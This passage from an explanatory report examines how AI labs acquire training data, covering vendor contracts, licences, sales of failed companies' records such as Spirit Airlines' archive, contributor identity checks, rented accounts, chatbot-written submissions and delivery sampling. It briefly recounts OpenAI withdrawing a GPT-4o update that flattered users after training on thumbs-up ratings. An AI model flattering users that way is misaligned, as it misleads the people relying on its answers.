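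Birch backs that claim with an indemnity, a promise to pay the lab's legal costs and damages if a third party sues. Vendors usually try to cap the amount, often at the price of the contract, which here is $2.4 million. If the lab had to discard the model and train again on 2,000 replacement tasks, the computing alone would cost about $4.8 million at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 a task. Birch also has only five months' cash, so the lab should ask for proof of insurance.

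An audit right lets the lab inspect Birch's records, including the contributors' forms and the edit history. The contract also has to require Birch to keep those records, because the audit right is useless without them. Even after training, the lab can use an audit to find out whether the billing clerk supplied one suspect task or ninety, which makes it easier to decide whether to retrain.

Birch's promises bind only Birch. If Birch hires a subcontractor, the lab needs a clause that requires Birch to put the same duties in the subcontract, and ideally one that lets the lab enforce them directly. A single missing agreement between the task's writer and the lab leaves the task without a valid transfer of rights. A later signature can often fix this, if someone can still find the writer.

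A breach-notice clause sets a deadline, usually in hours or days, for the vendor to tell the lab that an outsider has broken into the vendor's systems. Prompt notice can keep suspect data out of the next training run, but it can't protect finished runs or get stolen files back.

A contract can promise deletion that is hard to carry out once a model has been trained on the data. The lab can delete Birch's files, but it cannot simply remove their effect on the model, because each training example slightly changed the same numbers that all the others changed. The dependable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before the data arrived and train again. A good clause therefore specifies whether the lab must erase the files, leave them out of future training or withdraw the model. Regulators can also require a model's withdrawal. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum,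 a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, and in 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that European regulators could order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

### Licences from publishers and platforms

A licence from a publisher or platform is the cleanest route to existing material because the seller is a solvent company that knows what data it holds. The best-known platform deal is Google's with Reddit, which Reuters reported in February 2024 to be worth about $60 million a year. Reddit's users own their posts, but the terms they accept let Reddit license those posts to others.

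Whether a publisher can license its books for AI training depends on old contracts with authors. In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors to opt in to a three-year licence for an unnamed technology company. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, put the price at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. When the academic publisher Taylor & Francis made a deal with Microsoft that year, many of its authors complained that nobody had told them about it or let them opt out. Both publishers may have acted within their rights, but a lab takes on more risk when a publisher hasn't asked its authors, because some contracts may not grant the rights the publisher thinks it has.

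HarperCollins's price is higher than the roughly $3,000 that Anthropic paid for each pirated book, but this doesn't show that piracy is cheaper, because the two payments bought different things. The licence allowed future use for a fixed term, while the settlement ended a dispute about past conduct after two years of litigation, in which Anthropic could have owed tens of billions of dollars.

When a three-year term expires, the lab can stop training on the books, but the models it has already trained keep what they learned. Unless the contract says that those models may stay in use, the two sides will have to argue about it later.

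### Data from a product's own users

A lab can collect training data from its own product instead of buying it. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on users' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. The change did not apply to business customers' data. Anthropic told users that if they opted out later, it would exclude their chats from future training but would not change models already trained on them.

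Terms like these show what a lab is allowed to do with the data, but not how much of it the lab uses. Users can also grant only the rights they hold. An accountant who pastes a client's tax return into a chatbot can accept the lab's terms for the accountant's own words, but not on the client's behalf. A publisher can at least check its contracts, but a lab with millions of users has no practical way to ask each of them who owns what they pasted.

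A company also can't safely rewrite its terms to cover data it already has. The FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly adopting more permissive terms, such as ones that allow AI training, could be unfair or deceptive.

### The trade in failed companies' records

Labs want agents that can do office work, but most examples of office work are private. A log-in fault might leave a support ticket, a discussion between two engineers, an email to the customer and a change to the code, which together show how people solved the problem. Start-ups that close leave thousands of sets of records like these, and in 2026 selling them became an ordinary part of closing down.

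*MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America, reports that Keelan Miskell, who wound down a crypto start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for records from Slack, Google, Notion and Figma. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, brokered the sale. Its data marketplace, Asset Hub, opened in April and had handled more than 150 deals by October.

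Mercor has also approached companies that had not failed. According to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), Mercor wrote to Warmly, an AI start-up, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Slack messages, code, documents and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive turned down this offer and several similar approaches from data companies.

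The only large growth figure in the same article is for Protege, which helps companies work out whether their data is fit to sell. Protege had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same part of 2025. That total covers all of its data deals, so it doesn't measure the trade in dead companies' records. SimpleClosure expected Asset Hub to return a little over $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026.

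Buyers pay these sums without much public evidence that the data works. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released a test comparing real company records with the alternatives.

The rights are harder to establish here than with a publisher. A company usually owns its employees' messages, but its archive also contains files from customers, suppliers and investors. The software it used may also impose limits. McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* reported that Slack has barred other software firms from searching or storing messages, even where the customer agrees. That rule covers other firms' software, so it may not apply to a company that downloads its own archive before closing.

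Sellers may also lack the right to sell personal data. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to. The United States is more permissive. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, but that no federal law bans such sales.

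Most of the contract clauses are also of little use when the seller is about to shut down. A start-up with no money left can't honour an indemnity, and once it closes, nobody is left to answer an audit request. The buyer has to rely on the broker or hold back part of the price.

### Spirit Airlines and the limits of removing names

The largest known sale was supervised far more closely. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Even if the rest of the archive were worthless, the bid would come to less than two cents a message.

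Google said it would receive no personal information, because a third party would remove it first. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* examined the August sale agreement and found that Google could choose that third party, paid for its work and had a right to comment on the process. Mercor had offered $7 million on condition that it could take the raw data, including the personal information, and clean it itself.

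The agreement also required the cleaning to preserve "referential integrity across the data set". This means that each employee's name is replaced with the same code throughout. The consistent codes make the archive useful because they let a model follow one person's work from a ticket to an email to a fix, but they also make people easier to recognise. For example, employee 20418 might approve pilots' rosters in Detroit, complain about a broken lift on a particular morning and take leave for a wedding in June. A former colleague could identify that person from a few such messages, even if no single message was enough.

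In 2006, AOL published three months of search queries with numbers in place of users' names. Each user's searches were still linked under one number, and reporters at The New York Times soon used them to identify a 62-year-old woman in Georgia.

In August, the flight attendants' union objected that Spirit Airlines' sale of data to Google protected customers much better than staff. It asked the court to remove everything that could identify employees, but did not ask it to stop the sale (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). By November the union had won much of what it asked for. Google agreed to exclude medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, will check the cleaned data. Google must also keep the data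 confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). The judge approved the sale on 17 November.

These terms are an improvement, and the independent check matters most because it doesn't depend on the buyer's good faith. A promise not to re-identify people is weaker because it can't bind someone who steals the data. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reported that the promise would also bind anyone to whom Google sold access. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, made a similar point to Smalley about data that someone copies, licenses or steals.

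Removing names also doesn't protect business secrets. Spirit's archive includes board presentations, lenders' materials and opinions on the fairness of proposed mergers, which investment banks typically write. Some of that information may belong to firms that took no part in the sale.

Employees of a failed start-up are unlikely to get comparable protection. The Spirit sale went through a public court, with a privacy ombudsman, a union and about 120 members of Congress watching. A founder can sell a Slack archive through a broker without a judge's approval, and former staff may never find out.

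For private sales like these, the buyer depends mostly on the seller's own account of its cleaning. In *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor tells prospective sellers that its software irreversibly masks more than 60 types of sensitive identifier while preserving business context, and concludes that the result falls outside most privacy rules. Under European law, the test is whether someone could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, regardless of how many types of identifier are masked. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that the answer can differ between the company that holds the key linking coded records to people and a recipient that doesn't. Mercor could be right about a particular dataset, but the more context its software preserves, the harder the claim is to defend.

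### Work from contractors' past jobs

A lab can get similar material from individuals. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a project in which OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors for real files from past or current jobs, along with the request that had prompted each one. Storyboard18 lists Word documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories among the files they wanted. Contractors were to remove confidential and personal details before uploading the files, with help from a tool called Superstar Scrubbing.

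Both accounts repeat a single report by Wired, so they do not confirm each other. Wired's sources included a company presentation, which is good evidence of what contractors were asked to do but much weaker evidence of how many real files they uploaded or what was in them.

Lawyers quoted in the coverage saw a serious risk in relying on contractors to decide what is confidential. Scrubbing tools also can't change who owns a document. A consultancy still owns a slide deck after a consultant removes the client's name from it.

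In April 2026, Mercor was also offering to buy people's past work, including three-dimensional scenes with camera and motion data, according to *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI* (Mishra, 2026), a short summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Much of this material is probably covered by confidentiality agreements.

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has argued that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. This is largely true in law for general skill, but not for files or secrets, even secrets the employee has memorised. Zeff found that Mercor had also advertised for start-up founders or technical chiefs who could authorise access to a large codebase, and that a few had accepted. This is a sounder way to buy code because a founder may have the authority to license it, but the lab should still ask for the board's written approval.

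### Public datasets and their licences

Public datasets come with a licence that anyone can read. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, checked how reliable those licences were. It traced more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning from the sites that host them back to their creators' own pages and papers, then compared the licences it found there with the ones on the hosting sites.

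Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and when they did list one, it was wrong more than half the time. If both rates applied to the same 100 datasets, fewer than 15 would be correctly labelled. Many of the errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. Careful tracing cut the share with no known licence to about 30%.

These figures describe hosting sites in 2023, and some labels have improved since. The group found a deeper problem in a 2024 study of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use. For example, a researcher can attach a permissive licence to a collection of film subtitles without owning the rights to any of them.

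Purchased data can have the same flaw. A contractor who copies questions from a public dataset with a non-commercial licence passes that restriction on to the vendor and the lab, probably without mentioning it. The lab can catch some of this copying by comparing each delivery with well-known public datasets.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever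 is higher.

The template covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. It requires the most detail about web scraping, for which large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they used. For commercial licences, a provider has to state only whether it has any and for what kind of content, such as text or images. It must name other private datasets if they are already publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. Google would therefore probably have to list the Spirit archive, which is publicly known, but a lab that bought a start-up's Slack messages for $15,000 could describe them simply as business data.

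California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It requires a high-level summary of the training datasets, including their sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

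The Californian law requires developers to disclose more about purchased data than the European template does, but the term "high-level" leaves them a lot of discretion. In the statements they posted when the law took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic group their data into broad categories, such as public web content, data from third parties, users' data and synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of it is licensed and that some may be copyrighted or personal. Neither company names a vendor of expert work in its statement or its system cards.

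Smaller developers have sometimes been more open. Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, published a completed European summary for its small model SmolLM3. Readers can look up the datasets it lists because SmolLM3's training data was already public. For a model trained on private purchases, these filings can show that the developer bought data, but not whether the seller had the right to sell it.

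## Checking the people who write the examples

When Birch tells the lab that a former billing clerk wrote a task and signed over the rights to it, Birch relies on its own checks of the clerk's identity. It has to confirm that the clerk exists, has the experience they claim, and is still the person doing the work months later. The lab usually sees only the finished tasks. A researcher at one of the newer labs raised this problem with Barber and Denain, asking, "How do you make sure they're actually verified?"

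### How vendors admit contributors

Mercor first has an AI system interview applicants. In an article drawing on interviews with more than 30 workers, 硅星人Pro describes how the system interviewed a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, over webcam and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work, on condition that she sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software.

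According to Mercor's *Background Check*, a guidance page for contractors, the company verifies identity, credentials and criminal history. Mercor uses an outside company, Persona, to check identity, and can automatically revoke a contract before work starts if the background check fails. A credential check can range from asking a medical board to confirm a licence to glancing at a scanned diploma, so a lab should ask which kind it is paying for.

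AI interviews are cheap enough to give to every applicant, and some evidence suggests that they select well. In a 2025 field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, Jabarian and Henkel found that AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers than interviews by human recruiters, and 17% higher retention after a month. But the experiment did not test whether an AI interviewer can tell a cardiologist from someone reading out a chatbot's answers.

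Scale AI runs a platform called Outlier, where contractors find and complete tasks. According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company and Persona may collect contractors' identity documents, selfies, and video or audio recordings. They do this at sign-up and at regular intervals afterwards to check contractors' identity and skills.

Labs have published very little about qualification tests. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an exception. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants labelled examples that OpenAI's researchers had also labelled, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to grade. OpenAI generally looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Its researchers could get to know 40 people's work fairly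 well, which no lab can do for Mercor's workforce of about 30,000.

A lab could still pick 20 of a vendor's contributors at random and have its own expert talk to each for ten minutes about the work they claim to have done. If one in ten of the vendor's contributors had invented their experience, and the expert could always tell, the lab would have an 88% chance of catching at least one.

### How vendors supervise the work

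Mercor monitors contractors with a program called Insightful, which times them to the second. Workers told 硅星人Pro that Mercor may not pay for time the program classes as unproductive, and that if they stop typing for a few minutes, they get a message asking whether they are still working.

Insightful, which makes the program, says in its marketing that Mercor had seen fraud among its contractors when it decided to buy. Insightful also cites a survey in which 41% of managers in technology, security and fraud prevention knew their company had hired a fraudulent candidate. A company with one impostor among 30,000 workers would count towards that 41%, so the figure doesn't measure how many contractors are impostors.

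Scale monitors screens on some Outlier projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined the notice that Scale gave contributors in August. Scale takes an image of the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. It normally deletes the images after seven days but can keep video for 90. Meridial, another platform, reserves the right in its *Privacy Policy* to record the full screen and to use the camera to check a worker's face and track their eyes.

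Vendors also have contributors review each other's work. In Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics, which other workers then reviewed. Some contractors only grade other people's rubrics. Peer review can catch a wrong date or a vague instruction, but a reviewer who sees only the finished answer has little way of knowing who wrote it.

### Rented accounts

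Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account in Canada earns far more than one in India. This difference supports a black market in accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. In one arrangement, a verified owner in a rich country lets someone elsewhere do the tasks, and the two split the pay.

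The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya responded. One said that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another, a mathematician, showed evidence that he had been working on an Italian account through a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection in another country. These proxies are harder for platforms to detect than ordinary VPNs.

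AlgorithmWatch did not measure how common these account sales are. One dealer claimed to prepare ten accounts a day, but dealers have reason to exaggerate, and some take the buyer's money without delivering an account. The reporters paid one seller $100 and received nothing. In another test they stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so they did not find out whether that check would have stopped them. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that it catches some of them.

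Rented accounts are hard to detect because the owner cooperates, providing a real passport and taking a selfie whenever the platform asks for one. A vendor can look for several accounts whose earnings go to the same wallet, or for a worker registered as Italian who always works Nairobi office hours. The most direct check is to ask the worker to show their face, without warning, during paid work.

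The work itself may be good, since the mathematician in Nairobi may know more mathematics than the account's owner. But the person who signed away the rights didn't write the task, so the lab may not own what it paid for, and a stranger has read its confidential instructions. If the lab ordered Italians' preferences between two answers, it has bought someone else's preferences instead.

Account dealers also make it easier for workers and reviewers to collude. If one person controls both a worker's account and a reviewer's, the reviewer will approve almost everything from that worker while treating other people's tasks normally. A vendor can search its logs for such pairs. Assigning reviewers at random prevents most of the problem. If someone controls 40 accounts in a pool of 1,000, all of which can review, a task from one of the 40 has about a 4% chance of going to another. If two randomly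 chosen reviewers must approve each task, the chance that the same person controls both is about one in 670. Vendors don't seem to have published any figures on collusion.

### Answers written by chatbots

Data vendors forbid contributors to use chatbots, because customers are paying for human expertise. A lab that receives chatbot answers may pay $1,000 for something its own model could have written for a few cents, with the same mistakes it wanted an expert to correct. The answers may also come from a competitor's model, whose terms of use typically forbid training rival models on its output.

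The best measurements of chatbot use cover ordinary online crowd workers. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a chatbot for a summarising task, but they studied only 44 people, when ChatGPT was still new. In a later experiment on another platform, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and blocking copy and paste cut use by about half. In a 2025 paper by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants in an online survey admitted using a chatbot to help answer open-ended questions.

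None of these studies covers the doctors and lawyers who work for Mercor or Scale, and no comparable figure for them seems to be public. Experts have more to lose if a vendor catches them cheating, but they also save more time by doing it, because their tasks can take hours. Employees of data companies told 硅星人Pro that filtering out chatbot text is a constant battle, which suggests that the problem is not rare.

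Quality checks are a poor way to detect chatbot use. In the later experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, chatbot-assisted summaries were good but unusually similar to each other, and people who were asked not to use chatbots wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. A reviewer who rewards completeness could therefore favour contributors who used chatbots. Comparing answers across contributors is more revealing, because strangers rarely organise their answers in the same way.

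Vendors can also use detectors, programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text. Early ones were unreliable. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that on average they wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. The best detectors have since improved a lot. Jabarian and Imas reported in 2025 that the strongest commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer, though an open-source one still flagged a large share of human writing. They did not test rubrics, whose short, formulaic lines give a detector little evidence.

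Even a good detector can lead a vendor to accuse many honest people. Suppose 200 of a vendor's 10,000 contributors, or 2%, submit chatbot answers. The vendor tests one answer from each person with a detector that catches 90% of chatbot text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It will flag 180 cheats and 98 of the 9,800 honest contributors, so about 35% of those it flags will be innocent. If 30% of contributors cheated, the same detector would flag 2,700 cheats and 70 honest people, and fewer than 3% of those flagged would be innocent.

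Testing every answer creates more false accusations. If each honest person submits 50 answers a month and errors are random, about 40% of these people, or nearly 3,900, will get at least one false flag. A vendor that acted only after five flags would accuse one or two honest people a month, and would still catch almost anyone who used a chatbot for most of their work. But errors aren't entirely random. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be flagged every month, so a person should look at the evidence before the vendor withholds pay. Drafts and edit histories help because they show whether an answer took shape over two hours or appeared all at once.

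### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy non-profit in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. Regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands received one complaint each and Austria's received two, and none of them has ruled.

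noyb's complaints allege that trackers from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on the pages where people worked. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that another tracker, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Reuters, adds that DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that such records could be used to replay a whole work session. noyb also says that Persona's face checks were invasive and that workers had to repeat them without explanation. Four workers asked Scale for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none got an answer.

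Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it needs the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people correctly. It said contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves and it does not sell their personal data.

Scale's own documents complicate its point about consent. As Popular AI noticed, Scale tells contributors in the screen-monitoring notice that its legal basis under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. That basis requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. A contributor who refuses monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on projects that require it.

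In its September 2025 privacy policy, Scale gave legitimate interests as its legal basis for identity checks too. That is harder to defend, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A legitimate interest is not enough by itself, and the company usually needs explicit, freely given consent. Scale wrote that contributors may in some circumstances be able to prove their identity another way. Consent to the face scan is more likely to be freely given if that alternative is easy to use and contributors who choose it don't lose work.

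The advertising trackers are easier to judge, because telling LinkedIn which page a worker has open doesn't help confirm who the worker is. Scale acknowledges in its policy that it shares personal information with advertising networks to market itself. It could keep their trackers off its work pages without weakening any of its checks.

Repeated face checks are intrusive, but a vendor that checks a face only at sign-up can't tell when the owner has handed the account to someone else. A vendor could reduce the intrusion by checking at random moments, explaining why, and deleting the images once they match. Scale keeps measurements of contributors' faces for up to two years after they last use the service, which also gives thieves more to steal. The lab needs only a worker number that stays the same across deliveries and the date that worker last passed a check.

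The screen images raise the same problem as the detectors. Scale says that in severe cases it can suspend an account or withhold pay based on a single capture. Someone who works six hours a day for 20 days generates about 7,200 captures. If software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000 at random, about half of honest workers on that schedule would trigger at least one false alarm each month. Scale has not published its error rate.

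### Pay, deadlines and secrecy

Nearly everyone who spoke to 硅星人Pro said that Mercor's projects became more demanding as they went on, while the time allowed and the pay went down. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first and was harder, because she had to write questions that the model would answer incorrectly.

One retail expert said her project cut the time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. In response, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite the prompt if it did. A screenwriter called Chris, also a pseudonym, stopped the timer while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over. In both cases the vendor's records would show someone finishing on time, so a manager could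 reasonably conclude that the deadline was long enough.

Outlier's bonuses may also encourage haste. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. Careless work often shows up as very short completion times, or as the same choice repeated across preference comparisons. Vendors also mix in gold tasks, which have known answers, to measure accuracy.

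These accounts come from workers who chose to speak to reporters and researchers, so they can't show how often pressure leads to bad data. The experiments are older and mostly involve simple tasks. In 2009 Mason and Watts found that higher pay led online workers to do more work but not better work. Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for accuracy improved proofreading. Together, these findings suggest that a lab gains little by just paying a vendor more, and should ask what contributors earn bonuses for. The experiments don't settle whether pay affects who applies, which probably matters more when the job needs a specialist, such as a surgeon.

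The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Mercor's contracts forbid contractors who work out the customer's name from sharing it, even with colleagues. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* found that data workers often don't know what their labels are for. In 2013, Chandler and Kapelner tested how knowing the purpose affects the work by asking about 2,500 online workers to mark objects in medical images. Those who were told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers did more work than those who were told nothing about the purpose, but were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy fell only among people who believed their work would be discarded.

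Keeping the lab's name secret probably does little harm by itself. Hiding the purpose of the work can do more harm, because contributors have to guess what counts as a good answer. A former tutor told 硅星人Pro that he marked the start and end of speech in recordings to the millisecond, and could only guess that the aim was to make AI conversation more natural. If that was the aim, he couldn't know whether an "mm-hm" in the middle of someone else's sentence should count as a turn. A lab could tell contributors this without revealing its name or product.

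Nobody appears to have tested how sudden project closures affect quality, but they disrupt training and supervision. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. For her next project, the introductory call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she then worked until she had to sleep. A lab that pauses and restarts orders should expect a different and less experienced group each time. It can ask the vendor how many of the original contributors remain and whether the time limits have changed.

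### Volunteers and product users

A vendor can ask a contractor for a passport and withhold pay, but a lab can check much less about volunteers. In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated about 160,000 messages for OpenAssistant, a public dataset for training chatbots. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Volunteers have no financial reason to cheat, but a lab that trains on their ratings gets the preferences of the people who chose to take part.

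Product users are even harder to check. A lab knows a user's email address and perhaps a payment card, but when someone marks a medical answer as helpful, the lab usually can't tell whether that person is a doctor. It can't reasonably record a customer's screen or demand a selfie before accepting a thumbs-up. It can limit the weight of any one account's feedback and ignore feedback from new accounts, which also makes it harder to manipulate the model by opening hundreds of accounts.

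Genuine users can also make a model worse without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Identity checks would not have helped, because the ratings came from real customers who liked what they read.

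## Accepting or rejecting a delivery

Birch has delivered the first 250 of its hospital-billing tasks, and the lab has to decide whether to pay for them and train on them. Even if a real billing clerk wrote every task, some may contain mistakes, and some graders may give full marks to wrong answers. Labs have not published the procedures they use for purchased data. The steps below combine ordinary software practice with methods that OpenAI, Scale AI and academic researchers have described for public coding tasks. They run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

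### Opening the delivery

An environment is a program written outside the lab, so the lab first runs it on an isolated machine with no internet connection, no stored passwords and none of the lab's other data. If the program tries to contact an outside server, the vendor should explain why. The lab then scans the files for malicious code and checks the software components against public lists of known security flaws. Text deliveries need scanning too, because a spreadsheet or PDF can carry malicious code.

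OpenEnv, a project that Hugging Face and Meta launched in October 2025, has a public checklist for environments. In *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex propose that each container carry a digital signature and a software bill of materials, which lists every component inside. A valid signature shows who released the container and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the answers inside are right. Building the container twice from the same source code should also give identical results, so that a buyer who has read the code knows what it is running. The checklist is still a proposal, and Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* lists automatic validation among future plans.

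Next, software checks that every task has all its parts and that the contributor's number and the date are filled in. It also looks for duplicates of tasks in the same delivery or earlier ones, because the lab would pay twice for the same task and training would give it twice the weight. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, such as an appeal about a knee operation that reappears with "hip" in place of "knee", the software counts the runs of words that two tasks share.

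The search for personal data starts with text that matches common patterns, such as those of phone numbers, email addresses and insurance numbers. Pattern matching would catch a patient's policy number but could miss a letter describing a rare operation in a small town, so a person should also read some of the files that pass.

The lab also has to search the delivery for questions from the benchmarks it uses to measure its models, because a model can score higher on questions it has trained on without becoming more capable. Some benchmark files contain a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for, but a contributor who copies out one question probably won't copy the string. Z Finance reports that some Chinese data companies reword benchmark questions to help model makers raise their scores. An exact search won't find reworded questions, so the lab has to compare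 meanings as well as words.

### How many examples to read

Software can't reliably tell whether an appeal letter makes a good argument, so people have to read part of the delivery. In acceptance sampling, the lab inspects a random sample and uses the result to decide whether to accept or reject the whole delivery.

Suppose a different vendor delivers 50,000 written demonstrations, and 100 of them are bad. A randomly chosen demonstration is bad with probability p = 0.002. All n demonstrations in a random sample are fine with probability (1 - p)^n, so the sample contains at least one bad one with probability 1 - (1 - p)^n. For a sample of 500, that is 1 - 0.998^500, or about 63%. The lab would need to read about 1,500 to reach 95%.

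This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad example when they read one. If they recognise only one in ten, p effectively falls to 0.0002, and reviewers who read a sample of 500 have about a 10% chance of catching any. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 15,000 demonstrations, nearly a third of the delivery. Reviewers could easily miss nine in ten if the bad examples are specialist answers with a wrong figure, or if a saboteur wrote them to look ordinary.

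A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a delivery contains nothing harmful. Even with perfect reviewers, a sample of 500 good demonstrations only rules out a bad rate above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This delivery could still contain about 300 bad demonstrations.

Reading can also be slow. *QUEST* (2026), which describes training an AI research assistant on machine-made tasks, includes a human audit of 100 tasks picked at random from the final training set. Some tasks had more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and took over an hour each to inspect. At an hour each, one person working full time would need about nine months to inspect 1,500 tasks.

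The lab can often do better by choosing the sample carefully. It has to draw from the whole delivery, since a vendor that pads its orders may put the good work first. It can also sample by contributor. Suppose 500 people each wrote 100 of the 50,000 demonstrations, and one of them wrote all 100 bad ones. If the lab reads one demonstration from each person, it is certain to read a bad one. If it reads 500 picked at random, it will miss them all 37% of the time. Sampling by contributor works only if the vendor supplies reliable contributor numbers, and it gains little if the bad examples are spread evenly across contributors.

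Almost every delivery has some ordinary mistakes, so the lab wants to know how common they are. In Birch's pilot, 12% of the tasks were bad. The lab might read 50 of the 250 new tasks and accept the delivery if no more than eight are bad. It would then accept a delivery about 89% of the time if 12% of the tasks were bad, about 28% of the time if 20% were bad, and about 1% of the time if 30% were bad. Reading more tasks would make the lab less likely to reject a good delivery or accept a bad one.

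### Gold tasks

A lab that orders preference comparisons can hide gold tasks, whose answers it already knows, among the prompts it sends the vendor, then score the vendor's answers to them when the work comes back. It can also use gold tasks to choose its own reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how engineers carefully labelled 50 coding tasks and used them to test every developer who applied to review the rest.

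A short gold test doesn't reliably separate more accurate people from less accurate ones. If the lab requires 18 correct answers out of 20, someone with 95% accuracy has about an 8% chance of failing, and someone with 80% accuracy has about a 21% chance of passing.

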